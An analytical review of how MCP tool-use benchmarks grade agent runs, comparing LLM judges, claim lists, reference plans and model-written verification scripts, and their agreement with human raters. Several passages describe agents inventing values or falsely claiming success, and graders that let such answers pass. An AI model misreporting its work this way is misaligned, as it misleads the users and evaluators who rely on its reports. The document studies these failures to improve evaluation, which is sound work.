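Under the prompt's rules, a subtask is done "perfectly" only if the agent chose the best possible tool, made no unnecessary calls and wrote a concise answer, among other conditions. A subtask with one redundant call therefore gets 0%, even if the result is correct. A judge that applies this rule literally will deduct points for inefficiency under both task fulfilment and planning.

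The prompt also says that most runs should get 4–6, and tells the judge to start from 4–5 and choose the lower score if in any doubt. A 5 could therefore mean that the agent met half of the requirements, or that the judge found no strong reason to move from the starting score.

These faults probably affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models, because the same judge applies the same rubric to every model. Wang and colleagues also found that the judge agreed better with people when its prompt included explicit criteria, so an imperfect rubric can still be better than none.

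*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when MCP servers change their tools. It uses MCP-Bench's evaluation framework, with DeepSeek-Chat as the judge, but reports only task fulfilment and planning effectiveness. It keeps both scores on the 1–10 scale and doesn't combine them with rule-based rates.

Scoring task fulfilment and planning separately shows differences that an average would hide. On the original servers, Gemma 4 31B scored 5.05 for task fulfilment and 6.67 for planning, while GPT-4o scored 5.24 and 2.85. An average would put Gemma almost two points ahead, although GPT-4o did slightly better at fulfilling the tasks.

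Liu and colleagues average their results over five evaluations and describe the variances, all below 0.2, as low. For the three best models on the original servers, the variances in task fulfilment correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points. These models' average scores differ by only 0.08 points, so their ranking could easily have been different.

### The judge as author of the task

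In MCP-Bench, o4-mini writes the tasks and then judges the runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the two jobs need similar abilities and that o4-mini does both well at a reasonable price. But a single misunderstanding by o4-mini can affect both the tasks and the grades.

Suppose o4-mini writes a task that requires campground prices, mistakenly treating them as something the campground tool returns. A careful agent will report that it could not find any. The judge may then mark the requirement as missed, and is unlikely to question it because it makes the same mistake about the tool. A different judge might catch the error, but it would still receive the faulty task as its reference.

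People checked that the MCP-Bench tasks were realistic and possible, which should have removed some of these faults. An automatic filter also discarded tasks that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability, but a language model in the same task-writing process assigned that score.

Using one model for both jobs could also favour agents that approach tasks the way o4-mini would. The three highest-scoring models, GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, are all from OpenAI, like o4-mini. This could be due to bias or to a real difference in ability. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, from a different company, agreed with people about as well as o4-mini did when judging OpenAI models. This is some evidence against a strong bias in the judging, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the tasks.

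MCP-Bench's judge, o4-mini, is not one of the 20 models the benchmark tests, so no model grades its own runs. LiveMCPBench and MCP-AgentBench both include their judge among the models they test.

### The reference plan

The dependency analysis is one model's idea of how to do the task, and other routes may work just as well. To avoid penalising them, the prompt has the judge consider what proportion of the dependencies the agent handled correctly, without demanding that the agent follow the analysis exactly. However, the judge must also refer to the analysis when it explains its planning scores.

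A plan might first search for national parks near Denver and then request details of each one. An agent that already knows Rocky Mountain National Park is nearby could request its details immediately. This saves a call and may produce the same answer, but a judge that compares the trace with the plan may conclude that the agent skipped a step.

Wang and colleagues come close to treating a plan as a requirement in their manual analysis of GPT-5's planning failures. One category, which accounts for 21.5% of the failures, includes skipping "required tools" and replacing "mandated tools" with inappropriate ones. The rewritten requests are supposed to omit tool names, so the agent would not have known that any tool was mandatory. Departing from the plan doesn't show that the agent's choices were bad, though some of them may well have been.

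A simple test would be to score the same runs with and without the dependency analysis and check whether successful runs that took unusual routes score lower with it. Wang and colleagues tested the judge model, the rubric and the shuffling, but did not make this comparison.

### LiveMCPEval's pass or fail verdict

LiveMCPEval, the judge that Mo and colleagues built for LiveMCPBench, returns only success or failure. Its verdict is J = Evaluator(T, P, A, D), where T is the task, P is a list of key points, A is the trace of searches and tool calls, and D is the set of tool descriptions. The prompt also contains the agent's final response. The judge, which is DeepSeek-V3 by default, writes out its reasoning and then its verdict. A model's score is the share of the 95 tasks that the judge marks as successful, so Claude Sonnet 4's 78.95% means 75 successful tasks.

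The prompt adds two rules. The first is that information must come from a tool call, so a run fails if the agent supplied it from memory, even if correct. The second is that the judge must take into account that some tasks require the agent to create a file. The judge receives the call meant to create the file but doesn't open the file. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that traces and tool descriptions reflect what happened.

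Key points are the steps an agent must complete or the conditions it must meet. The students who proposed the tasks wrote the key points while completing the tasks themselves. Each point must describe a single action, relate to a specific tool or an observable result, and be checkable from the logs.

A language model can also generate key points from the task description. Mo and colleagues compare the two methods on a task that asks for a PDF report on trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese reading app:

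| Key points from people | Key points from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Get the current trends | Generate a PDF report |
| Generate a word cloud | Give it the required title |
| Create a Word document | Save it in the required folder |
| Write the Word document | Summarise the current trends |
| Convert the document to PDF | Include a word cloud |

Mo and colleagues conclude that the two lists cover similar steps in a different order. More importantly, the human list specifies one way to make the report, while DeepSeek-V3's list only describes the finished report. An agent that creates the PDF directly would satisfy every point on DeepSeek-V3's list but miss three on the human list. The prompt doesn't explain how to handle this case, so the judge has to decide whether the missing Word document matters. This may be one reason most of the judges Mo and colleagues tested agreed with people more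 often when using automatically generated points.

A pass or fail verdict is easier to interpret than a score of 0.428, but it can't show partial success. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. With the original tools, the agent searched all the trains between the two cities and got full marks. After a change to a tool's description, it searched only between one station in each city, and its score fell to 5. A judge like LiveMCPEval would have to either pass the incomplete list or give it the same fail as a missing list.

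### MCP-AgentBench's judge sees only the answer

MCP-Eval, the judge that Guo and colleagues use for MCP-AgentBench, receives only the user's query, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and it gives a verdict of pass or fail. The judge model is OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort.

Guo and colleagues withhold the trace from the judge because an agent can correct its own mistakes and a task may have several good ways to do it. Those are good reasons not to require a particular sequence of calls, but they don't justify hiding the trace. LiveMCPEval reads the trace without comparing it to a fixed sequence.

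A judge that doesn't see the agent's trace has to infer from the answer whether the agent used any tools. Its prompt tells it to accept specific external data as sufficient proof, without asking for a source. If the question is about the current time, for example, the answer "3:12 AM" is enough. But an agent could give the same answer by making up the time. The benchmark could instead determine tool use directly by checking whether the agent called a tool.

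The prompt also presents the reference answer only as a guide to what kind of tool the query needs and how much an agent could achieve. The instructions state that values that differ from it don't imply worse performance. An answer passes if it contains specific external data, addresses the user's main need and is plausible. Guo and colleagues describe MCP-Eval as prioritising a correct outcome, but these rules come closer to testing whether the outcome is believable.

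This leniency makes sense for live data, since the stored reference may be out of date. But Guo and colleagues also designed their queries to have deterministic, verifiable results where possible. The reference for a unit conversion, for example, doesn't go out of date, so a different value is probably wrong. The prompt has no separate rule for such cases, although a judge might still notice the error.

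The prompt also allows some missing information. For queries with several parts, the answer has to cover the main parts but not every detail. The judge decides which parts are the main ones, and another judge could reasonably choose differently.

People checked the reference answers, concentrating on the hardest queries. A language model attempted each query five times, and experts reviewed in detail those with a pass rate below 20%, meaning that all five attempts had failed.

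### One run under three judges

An invented run shows how much these instructions matter. A user asks for tomorrow's weather at a campground and the driving time from Denver. The agent looks up the weather correctly, but it doesn't check the route and makes up a driving time of 1 hour 40 minutes. The correct time is 1 hour 25 minutes. If each judge follows its instructions, the results should be roughly as follows:

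| Judge | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | About 0.6 | The weather call was valid, but the trace supports only one of the two claims |
| LiveMCPEval | Fail | The driving time didn't come from a tool call |
| MCP-AgentBench | Pass | Both parts of the answer are specific and plausible |

The MCP-Bench figure assumes that the judge's six scores are all 5. The three axes would then be 0.5 each and the rule-based part would be 1, for an overall score of 0.625. A verification script that looked up the driving time would reject the answer unless it allowed an error of at least 15 minutes.

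## How can scripts and judges be combined?

Grading a run means deciding what a correct run must contain and then checking whether this run contains it. In MCPMark, people set the requirements when they write a script, and the script checks the run against them. In MCP-Bench, o4-mini sets most of the requirements and does most of the checking.

MCP-Atlas gives a judge a list of facts to look for, and LiveMCP-101 gives it a fresh answer to compare with the agent's. DynamicMCPBench uses models to write the requirements and a program to check them. A more ambitious option is to have a model write the whole verification script.

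### A claim list and a judge

Each MCP-Atlas task has a claim list, a set of separate factual statements that a correct answer must contain. The lists average 4.7 claims and range from 1 to 23. According to Bandi and colleagues, experts wrote some of the claims and reviewed others that software had proposed.

The judge marks one claim at a time as "fulfilled" (1 point), "partially fulfilled" (0.5) or "not fulfilled" (0). Its prompt contains the claim and the agent's final answer. A program averages the points, and the run passes if the average is at least 0.75.

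In one example task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about ad controls. The user also wants the start date and locality of the company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate, which the agent has to find in Notion. The list has five claims:

1. The paper has a particular title.
2. The abstract has a particular text.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%.
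4. The three campaigns started on particular dates.
5. Their localities are National, International and International.

An answer that leaves out the localities scores 4/5, or 0.8, and passes, even though the user asked for them. An answer that reports only one of the three campaigns would probably get full marks for the paper and half marks for the other three claims, for a total of 3.5/5, or 0.7, and fail. This single oversight loses points on three claims because finding the dates and localities depends on noticing the tie.

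The number of claims also changes how strict the pass mark is:

| Claims in the list | Score with one claim missed | Verdict | Most claims a passing answer can miss |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0 | Fail | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fail | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | Fail | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Pass | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | Pass | 1 |
| 8 | 0.88 | Pass | 2 |
| 23 | 0.96 | Pass | 5 |

The verdict can therefore depend on how finely the task author divided the facts into claims. Suppose the list for the advertising task had the title and abstract in one claim, and the tie and dates in another. It would then have three claims, and the answer without localities would score 0.67 and fail.

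Bandi and colleagues also report results for other pass marks. The best model they tested, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 89.6% of tasks at 0.50, 82.2% at 0.75 and 71.2% at 0.90. At 0.90, a task with fewer than five claims passes only if every claim gets full marks, so 71.2% is the best of these estimates of how often the model left nothing out.

The judge doesn't receive the user's request, the trace or the state of any service. MCP-Atlas includes servers for Notion, Slack and local files, but the verdict depends only on the agent's final answer. The judge also isn't instructed to penalise false statements that the claims don't cover. An agent could give the correct abstract, add an invented account of the paper's influence, and still get full marks.

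A second model reads the trace only after a run has failed, to classify the cause. Its diagnosis doesn't affect the score.

The judge still decides whether the answer expresses each claim, whether an incomplete version deserves half a point, and how close a number has to be. The prompt accepts values within 5% of the claimed number, or within one percentage point for percentages. The investment profit of 7,500 dollars, which MCP-Universe's evaluator would reject for being a dollar too low, would pass. But if a claim gives a count of 40 open issues, 38 is also within 5%, although a count has only one correct value. To reject 38, the judge has to identify precision as "critical to the claim's meaning".

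These questions are much narrower than those in MCP-Bench, where the judge gives six scores from 1 to 10, and anyone who disputes a verdict can see which claim caused it. But the claim list doesn't seem to save much human work. Experts took an average of 4.6 hours to write, check and document each MCP-Atlas task, while each MCPMark task takes three to five hours, including the script.

### A reference run at the same time

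MCP-Atlas is limited to tasks whose answers would stay valid during the evaluation, because a stored claim list can go out of date. LiveMCP-101 instead stores a procedure for finding the answer.

Yin and colleagues gave each task an execution plan that lists the tool calls, their inputs and the code for processing the results. The plans average 5.4 calls. OpenAI's o3 drafted them, and experts spent about 120 hours revising them with help from language models. The team then checked each plan by hand in at least three runs.

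An evaluation has four steps:

1. A reference agent, GPT-4.1, receives the task and the plan, with instructions to follow every step exactly and add none of its own.
2. At the same time, the agent under test receives the task without the plan, along with 76 to 125 tools, many of them irrelevant.
3. A judge, also GPT-4.1, compares the two results and scores the tested agent from 1 to 5.
4. The run counts as a success only if the score is 5.

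The judge gives the trace a separate score, which doesn't affect the success rate. The prompt for that score allows the agent to take a different route from the plan.

A score of 5 means that the agent's output conveys the same information as the reference, while 4 allows minor omissions or small inaccuracies. A run succeeds only if it scores 5, so small flaws can turn a success into a failure. For GPT-5, this probably explains only a minority of failures. It succeeded on 58.4% of tasks, and its average result score was 73.0% when converted to a 0–100% scale. Its failed runs therefore averaged about 35%, or 2.4 on the original scale, well below 4.

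Yin and colleagues argue that the judge mainly has to handle differences in format, because the reference supplies an objective answer. This seems right for a task such as listing the titles and links of five GitHub issues. A strict script might reject a table in place of a numbered list, but the judge can accept it.

When the data can change, though, the judge also has to decide whether a difference comes from the service or from a mistake. The prompt instructs the judge to accept small fluctuations, such as a room price of 118 dollars instead of 120, but not to excuse material differences as a matter of timing.

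The size of a difference doesn't always show whether the agent made a mistake. In one task, an agent calculating views per minute for five YouTube videos wrote 81,999.9999 for a video whose correct figure was 81,833.3333. Yin and colleagues attribute this to an error in processing the tool's output. The figure is off by only 0.2%, less than the acceptable 1.7% difference in the room price. A judge that saw only the two results could easily attribute the difference to a few new views.

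A reference plan can also run at the right time but look up the wrong thing. The same task asks for the first five search results for "AI-generated art tools", but its published plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". If the benchmark used this plan, an agent that followed the user's wording would probably report different videos and fail. The discrepancy may exist only in the paper, since the analysis of the failed run doesn't list the agent's use of the original phrase as an error.

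LiveMCP-101 relies on model judgement twice when it grades a run. The reference agent, GPT-4.1, produces a reference answer, and the judge decides whether the tested agent's result matches it. The reference agent follows a plan checked by experts, which leaves it little freedom, but it still has to carry values from one step to the next and write the result. Without plans, GPT-4.1 solved only 36% of the tasks, so the quality of the reference answers depends heavily on the plans.

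### Required and forbidden effects

DynamicMCPBench, which Kamiński and colleagues released in July 2026, uses language models to work out what a run must contain, then scores the run without a judge.

One model proposes realistic goals for a set of MCP servers. An explorer agent pursues each goal on the live servers, and the benchmark records its trace. If the agent succeeds, a model from a different family turns the trace into a task specification. The specification contains a vague request for the agents under test, a list of required effects, any forbidden effects, and a partial order (which effects must come before others).

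To score a new run, a program checks four conditions:

- **Required calls:** the agent successfully called a suitable tool with the necessary inputs. A requirement can list several interchangeable tools.
- **Required values:** certain text appears in a tool result or the final message.
- **Forbidden effects:** the agent did none of the things that the specification rules out, such as deleting a record or writing to the wrong place.
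- **Order:** dependent effects happened in the right sequence. Independent ones can happen in any order.

The run passes only if it meets all four conditions, and the published scores are pass^3.

In the hotel booking example from the first section, a specification could require a successful cancellation of the 12 June booking, forbid cancelling the 21 June booking, and require a search before the cancellation. The agent that mistyped the booking number would fail because its cancellation call returned an error. An agent that cancelled both bookings would make the required call but still fail, because it also cancelled the 21 June booking.

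Kamiński and colleagues give a real example in which the user wants to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google. There are no forbidden effects and no required order, but there are six requirements:

| Required effect | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Company information | A call that names all three companies |
| Earnings | A call for quarterly earnings |
| Price history | A call to either of two tools, for a period of one year |
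| Balance sheets | A call for yearly balance sheets |
| Income statements | A call for yearly income statements |
| Report to the user | A final message that includes "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

The explorer agent requested earnings and financial statements separately for each company. But in the requirements as printed, only the first names the companies, so an agent could meet the second by requesting quarterly earnings for Apple alone. A handwritten script has the same kind of gap if it counts the rows of a table without checking the phone numbers.

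Kamiński and colleagues say the scoring never grades the final answer, though the last requirement is only a search of the final message for certain words. An agent that retrieved all the right figures and then swapped Microsoft's earnings with Google's would therefore pass. MCP-Atlas's method would catch the swap if the figures were in its claim list, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had retrieved them.

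The "effects" in this example are also tool calls, not changes in a service. For a task that changes something, tool calls are weaker evidence than the final state, which MCPMark checks.

The method allows less variation in the agent's route than the term "path-agnostic" suggests. Only 15.5% of the 4,651 required tool calls in the collection list more than one acceptable tool, and the rest each require one particular tool. The researchers checked 100 specifications by hand and found that all 67 listed alternatives were valid, but they did not measure how many valid alternatives were missing. Replaying recorded server responses restricts agents further.

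Benchmark builders can guard against faulty requirements by scoring the explorer's own trace against the specification and discarding the task if the trace fails. Kamiński and colleagues added this check after generating some of their tasks, and 104 of the 750 tasks in their evaluation fail it. The tested models passed 11.8% of runs on those tasks, compared with 55.2% on the others. Removing the 104 tasks raises each model's score by about six points without changing the ranking, which suggests that faulty requirements caused many of the failures.

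The benchmark also has an optional judge that can overturn a failed tool-call requirement if the agent achieved the same effect in another way, but can't turn a pass into a fail. The published scores don't use it, but Kamiński and colleagues tried four judge models on 4,500 failed requirements, and each overturned between 4.9% and 5.7% of them. These rates may understate how often the program rejects good alternatives. With recorded responses, many alternative calls return errors, so there may be no successful call for the judge to accept.

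With the optional judge off, no model scores the runs, but the verdict still depends on models' earlier decisions about which calls the task requires and which tools are interchangeable. People checked only a sample of those decisions. Unlike an ordinary judge's opinions, the decisions are the same for every agent, and anyone can inspect them before the runs, but a mistaken requirement penalises every agent that departs from it.

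### Verification scripts written by models

A model can also write an ordinary verification script from the task description, without a successful trace. This could make scripts practical for many more tasks. The best evidence on how well it works comes from benchmarks that don't use MCP, though some of their tasks are similar, such as handling a customer's request with tools connected to a database.

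Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system in which a coding agent writes the script before anyone has attempted the task. The agent receives the task and the initial state, but no reference solution and no official tests. Veritas adds three aids:

- a list of the evidence that the script will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for requirements that a task doesn't state
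- nine principles for writing scripts, for example that an empty run (one that does nothing) must fail and that a correct run must pass even if its form is unexpected

Another program then tests the script. If the script crashes or accepts a run known to be wrong, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

One instruction is to trust the database over the conversation whenever the database can show whether a requirement was met. This is meant to catch agents that report things they haven't done. In one customer-service task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. Zhang and colleagues removed the verification call from a good run but kept the part where the customer gives her date of birth. A script written without the three aids accepted the conversation as proof, while Veritas's script checked for the database record and correctly rejected the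 run.

To measure agreement with the official graders, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For example, if two graders each pass a third of the runs, they will agree on about 56% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.80. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a disagreement, and compared Veritas with seven other coding agents that used the same model without the three aids:

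| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Kappa for Veritas | Best kappa among the other seven |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench | Customer service with a database | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The 0.79 on τ²-bench is probably optimistic, because the researchers designed Veritas using the same tasks. They added the two benchmarks with the lowest scores after the design was final. Veritas's lead over the other agents is also uncertain, because most results come from a single attempt at writing the scripts. When the researchers repeated the τ²-bench test with one of the other agents, its kappa changed by 0.08.

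Most of the runs in these tests were also artificial, such as a reference solution, an empty run, or a good run with one step removed. Real attempts may be harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues did exclude official verdicts that failed their own checks, after finding faults in several official graders, including MCP-Atlas's judge.

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's scripts rejected 97% of the empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions (15 of 33). Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of the 189 runs lacked a verdict. The repair step may be part of the reason, because it catches scripts that accept a wrong run, but the agent has no correct run to help it find scripts that are too strict.

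In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in a larger test. They had 19 models write scripts for 222 tasks from six benchmarks and tried the scripts on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the scripts rejected 79% to 96% of incorrect solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

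The scripts accepted the smallest share of correct solutions, 28% on average, on tasks that involve the state of a service or an agent's interactions with it. These tasks are the closest to MCPMark's. The average was 40% for software repairs and 79% for tasks that only require the right tool calls. A benchmark that used such scripts without checking them would report far too many failures.

In a separate experiment with GPT-6-astra, the best of the 19 models, about a third of its scripts rejected every solution to their task. These scripts caused more than 93% of the false rejections. The published rates imply that the remaining scripts accepted over 90% of correct solutions. Testing each script on a single correct run could therefore expose the scripts that cause most false rejections.

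One of GPT-6-astra's scripts graded a banking task that involved a credit card application. The script rejected any run that used a tool not on its list of permitted tools. The model had left a read-only tool for looking up past disputes off the list, although the task allowed it. All nine correct solutions used this tool, so the script rejected them all.

In VerifierBench, models could test their scripts before submitting them, but testing often didn't help. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty scripts by GPT-6-astra. For eight, the model submitted the script even though it had never gotten a correct solution to pass. For the other eight, it tested only solutions that met the script's mistaken requirement. For example, a script that wrongly requires changes to one particular file will pass a test solution that changes that file.

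This suggests testing each script on at least two correct runs that take different routes, and on incorrect runs. MCPMark's procedure already includes one correct run, which would catch a script that rejects everything. A successful trace from an explorer agent, as in DynamicMCPBench, could serve the same purpose with less effort, if someone confirms that the run was correct.

A generated script contains a model's interpretation of what the task requires, including requirements that the user never stated. The script applies that interpretation consistently to every run. An expert can review the script by reading its code once, but to check an LLM judge, they have to review its verdicts on many runs.

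## How often do LLM judges agree with people?

The usual way to check an LLM judge is to have people grade some of the same runs and count how often the verdicts match. Four of the MCP benchmarks have published such a comparison:

| Study | What people graded | Raters | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues (LiveMCPBench) | 95 runs each by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Number not given | 81.05% on the Sonnet 4 runs |
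| Guo and colleagues (MCP-AgentBench) | 60 answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 experts | 91.67%, kappa 0.734 |
| Yin and colleagues (LiveMCP-101) | 30 tasks, with six agents | Experts, number not given | Weighted kappa above 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues (MCP-Bench) | The judge's scores on 50 tasks | 3 annotators | 1.43 out of 2 |

These results are not on a common scale, so the highest number doesn't necessarily belong to the best judge.

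### LiveMCPBench: 190 runs by two agents

Mo and colleagues compared the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, LiveMCPBench's default judge, with those of people who annotated the traces of the two best agents. The judge and the annotators agreed on 77 of 95 Claude Sonnet 4 runs (81.05%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 72% to 88%.

The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's passes that people confirmed with the share of people's passes that the judge found. Together with the agents' success rates, these are enough to work out how the verdicts split:

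| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both pass the run | 62 | 54 |
| Judge passes, people fail | 13 | 13 |
| Judge fails, people pass | 5 | 9 |
| Both fail the run | 15 | 19 |
| Agreement | 81.1% | 76.8% |

Human graders passed 67 of Sonnet 4's runs, and the LLM judge passed 75. The agent's success rate is therefore 70.5% by the human verdicts, rather than the published 78.95%.

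The judge was much better at recognising good runs than bad ones. It failed 5 of the 67 Sonnet 4 runs that people passed (7%), but passed 13 of the 28 that people failed (46%). Because people failed only 28 runs, the true value of the second rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

The study covers only the two strongest agents, and most of the others had success rates between 30% and 50%. If the judge accepts bad runs from weaker agents at a similar rate, it will overstate their success by more, because they have more bad runs.

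### What kappa adds

Raw agreement can be high simply because most runs pass. A program that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with people on 67 of Sonnet 4's 95 runs, only ten fewer than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the ten judges that Mo and colleagues tried on these runs, agreed with people on 56 (58.95%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. For DeepSeek-V3 and the human verdicts on Sonnet 4, the calculation is:

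```
judge passes 75/95 = 0.789        people pass 67/95 = 0.705

both pass by chance = 0.789 × 0.705 = 0.557
both fail by chance = 0.211 × 0.295 = 0.062
chance agreement    = 0.557 + 0.062 = 0.619

kappa = (0.811 - 0.619) / (1 - 0.619) = 0.50
```

On Opus 4's runs, DeepSeek-V3's kappa is 0.47, so its agreement with people is about halfway between chance and perfect. A program that marks every run as a pass agrees with people 70.5% of the time, but its kappa is 0 because chance would give the same agreement.

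The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. If people had passed 79% of the runs, as the judge did, 81% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.43. If people and the judge had each passed half the runs, the same agreement would give 0.62. Kappas from benchmarks with very different pass rates are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Why the judge passed failed runs

Mo and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. Their percentages correspond to these counts for the 40 disagreements across both agents:

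- In 18, the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished the task or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this.
- In 12, the judge and the people disagreed about whether the result was complete or only partial.
- In 7, they differed in how much they cared about details such as formatting.
- The other 3 were mostly mistakes by the human annotators.

In one example from the first group, the agent created the required file without finding the information that belonged in it. The judge passed the run because the trace showed the file being created. Mo and colleagues suggest that the judge overlooks such details when traces are very long and complex.

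They also argue that hallucination hardly affects the results. They found 11 errors caused by invented tool calls or outputs, and the judge caught 8, so undetected cases affected only 1.6% of the 190 runs. But this figure covers only made-up tool use. The judge also accepted an agent's mistaken belief that it had succeeded in 18 cases, or 9.5% of runs, which is the more relevant figure for anyone relying on the benchmark's success rates.

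To fix this, they propose that the judge take each requirement separately and find the evidence for it in the raw tool outputs. This seems sensible, since the judge would have to look for the missing information and not just for a file. They have not reported testing this.

### Ten judges voting

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. Mo and colleagues had ten models judge Sonnet 4's runs and took the verdict that received at least half of the votes. The result matched the human verdict on 74 of 95 runs (77.89%), three fewer than DeepSeek-V3 alone.

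The paper concludes that voting is the more robust choice when nobody knows which judge is good. This is fair, since the vote did far better than the worst judge. However, voting requires ten times as many judgements, and a few dozen human verdicts would probably be enough to rule out a judge as weak as DeepSeek-R1.

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If ten judges were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, counting half of the ties as correct. The individual judges' agreement with people ranged from 59% to 81%, and their vote's agreement was 78%. This suggests that the judges often went wrong on the same runs, a problem that adding more judges of the same kind would not fix.

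The study also reports a maximum of 97.89%, which counts a run as correct if any of the ten judges agreed with the human verdict. No voting rule could be expected to reach this, because someone would have to know which judge to believe on each run. The standard is also easy to meet with only two possible verdicts, since ten coin tosses would include at least one correct verdict 99.9% of the time. The figure does show that all ten judges disagreed with the human verdict on two of the 95 runs.

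### MCP-AgentBench: agreement close to that between experts

MCP-AgentBench's judge, which never sees the trace, agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 55 of 60 answers (91.67%, 95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.734. Guo and colleagues chose the answers at random from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, ten from each of the benchmark's six query categories, and the experts marked each one as pass or fail.

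This study also measured how much the experts agreed with each other, which gives an idea of how much agreement a judge could reasonably achieve. All three gave the same verdict on 52 of the 60 answers (86.67%). On each of the other eight, two experts agreed and the third differed, so a pair of experts agreed about 91% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.671.

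The judge therefore agreed with the majority about as often as one expert agreed with another. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority vote removes some of the individual experts' mistakes. Outside MCP, HealthAdminBench's human raters agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, so a judge that matches people on 92% of runs may have little room to improve.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the MCP-AgentBench result. First, the sample doesn't look much like the full benchmark. Agreement on 55 of 60 answers gives a kappa of 0.734 only if about four-fifths of the answers received the same verdict, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about half of the full benchmark. Second, the two figures imply that all five disagreements went in the same direction. The judge either rejected five answers that the experts accepted or accepted five that they rejected, and the published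 numbers aren't enough to tell which.

The other reason is that the experts spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each answer. Most reference answers in the benchmark are between 2,000 and 4,000 characters long, so this was hardly enough time to read everything and look up the facts again. Both the experts and the judge could have missed an invented but plausible figure, and that would have counted as agreement.

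### LiveMCP-101: a kappa that forgives near-misses

LiveMCP-101 reports the highest kappa. In a blinded study by Yin and colleagues, experts scored six agents, ranging from GPT-5 to Qwen3-32B, on 30 tasks, ten from each level of difficulty. The experts used the same rubric and prompts as the judge, GPT-4.1. For every agent, kappa between the experts and the judge was above 0.85 for the final results and above 0.78 for the traces.

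This is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which is suitable for scores on a scale. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a judge that gives a 1 where people give a 5 incurs 16 times the penalty of a judge that gives a 4. The benchmark's success rate counts only scores of 5, so it is affected by a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 but not by one between a 1 and a 4.

An invented set of 30 runs shows how far apart the two measures can be:

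| People's score | Judge's score | Runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |

The weighted kappa for these scores is nearly perfect at 0.96, but the judge and the people disagree in 8 of the 30 cases about whether the run succeeded, and the kappa for pass or fail is only 0.44. The real scores probably don't cluster so neatly at the top and bottom of the scale. Still, LiveMCP-101's weighted kappa of 0.85 can't be compared directly with MCP-AgentBench's 0.734 or LiveMCPBench's 0.50.

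Yin and colleagues argue that their judge mainly has to handle differences in format, which fits both the high agreement on results and the lower agreement on traces. Whether a result matches a reference is a fairly narrow question, whereas the quality of a trace depends on opinions about what counts as a sensible step.

Giving experts the judge's instructions shows whether the judge applies them as a person would. It is a weaker test of whether the verdicts are right, because an expert who compared results with a faulty reference would make the same mistake as the judge.

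### MCP-Bench: rating scores that the judge had already given

In the MCP-Bench study, Wang and colleagues showed three annotators the judge's scores instead of asking them to grade runs from scratch. The annotators rated each score 0 if they disagreed with it, 1 if they partly agreed and 2 if they fully agreed. The average rating was 1.43, which the paper describes as reasonably strong.

An average of 1.43 could mean, for example, that the annotators fully agreed with 43% of the scores and partly agreed with the rest, or that they fully agreed with about 72% and rejected the other 28%. These would be very different judges, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown or report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

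Seeing the judge's score first may also have influenced the annotators, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who would have given a run 4 out of 10 might see the judge's 6, find reasons for it and record partial agreement. The experts in the LiveMCP-101 study assigned their own scores, which is a better design.

Wang and colleagues separately report an average difference of 0.14 between the judge's scores and human scores, but they don't state the scale. This difference would be 14% of the range on a scale from 0 to 1, but negligible on a scale from 1 to 10.

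The study is more useful for comparing different versions of the judge, since anchoring probably raised all of their ratings:

| Judge model | Prompt | Average rating (0–2) |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | Full method | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | No explicit scoring criteria | 1.09 |
| o4-mini | No shuffling or averaging | 1.24 |
| o4-mini | Full method | 1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Full method | 1.48 |

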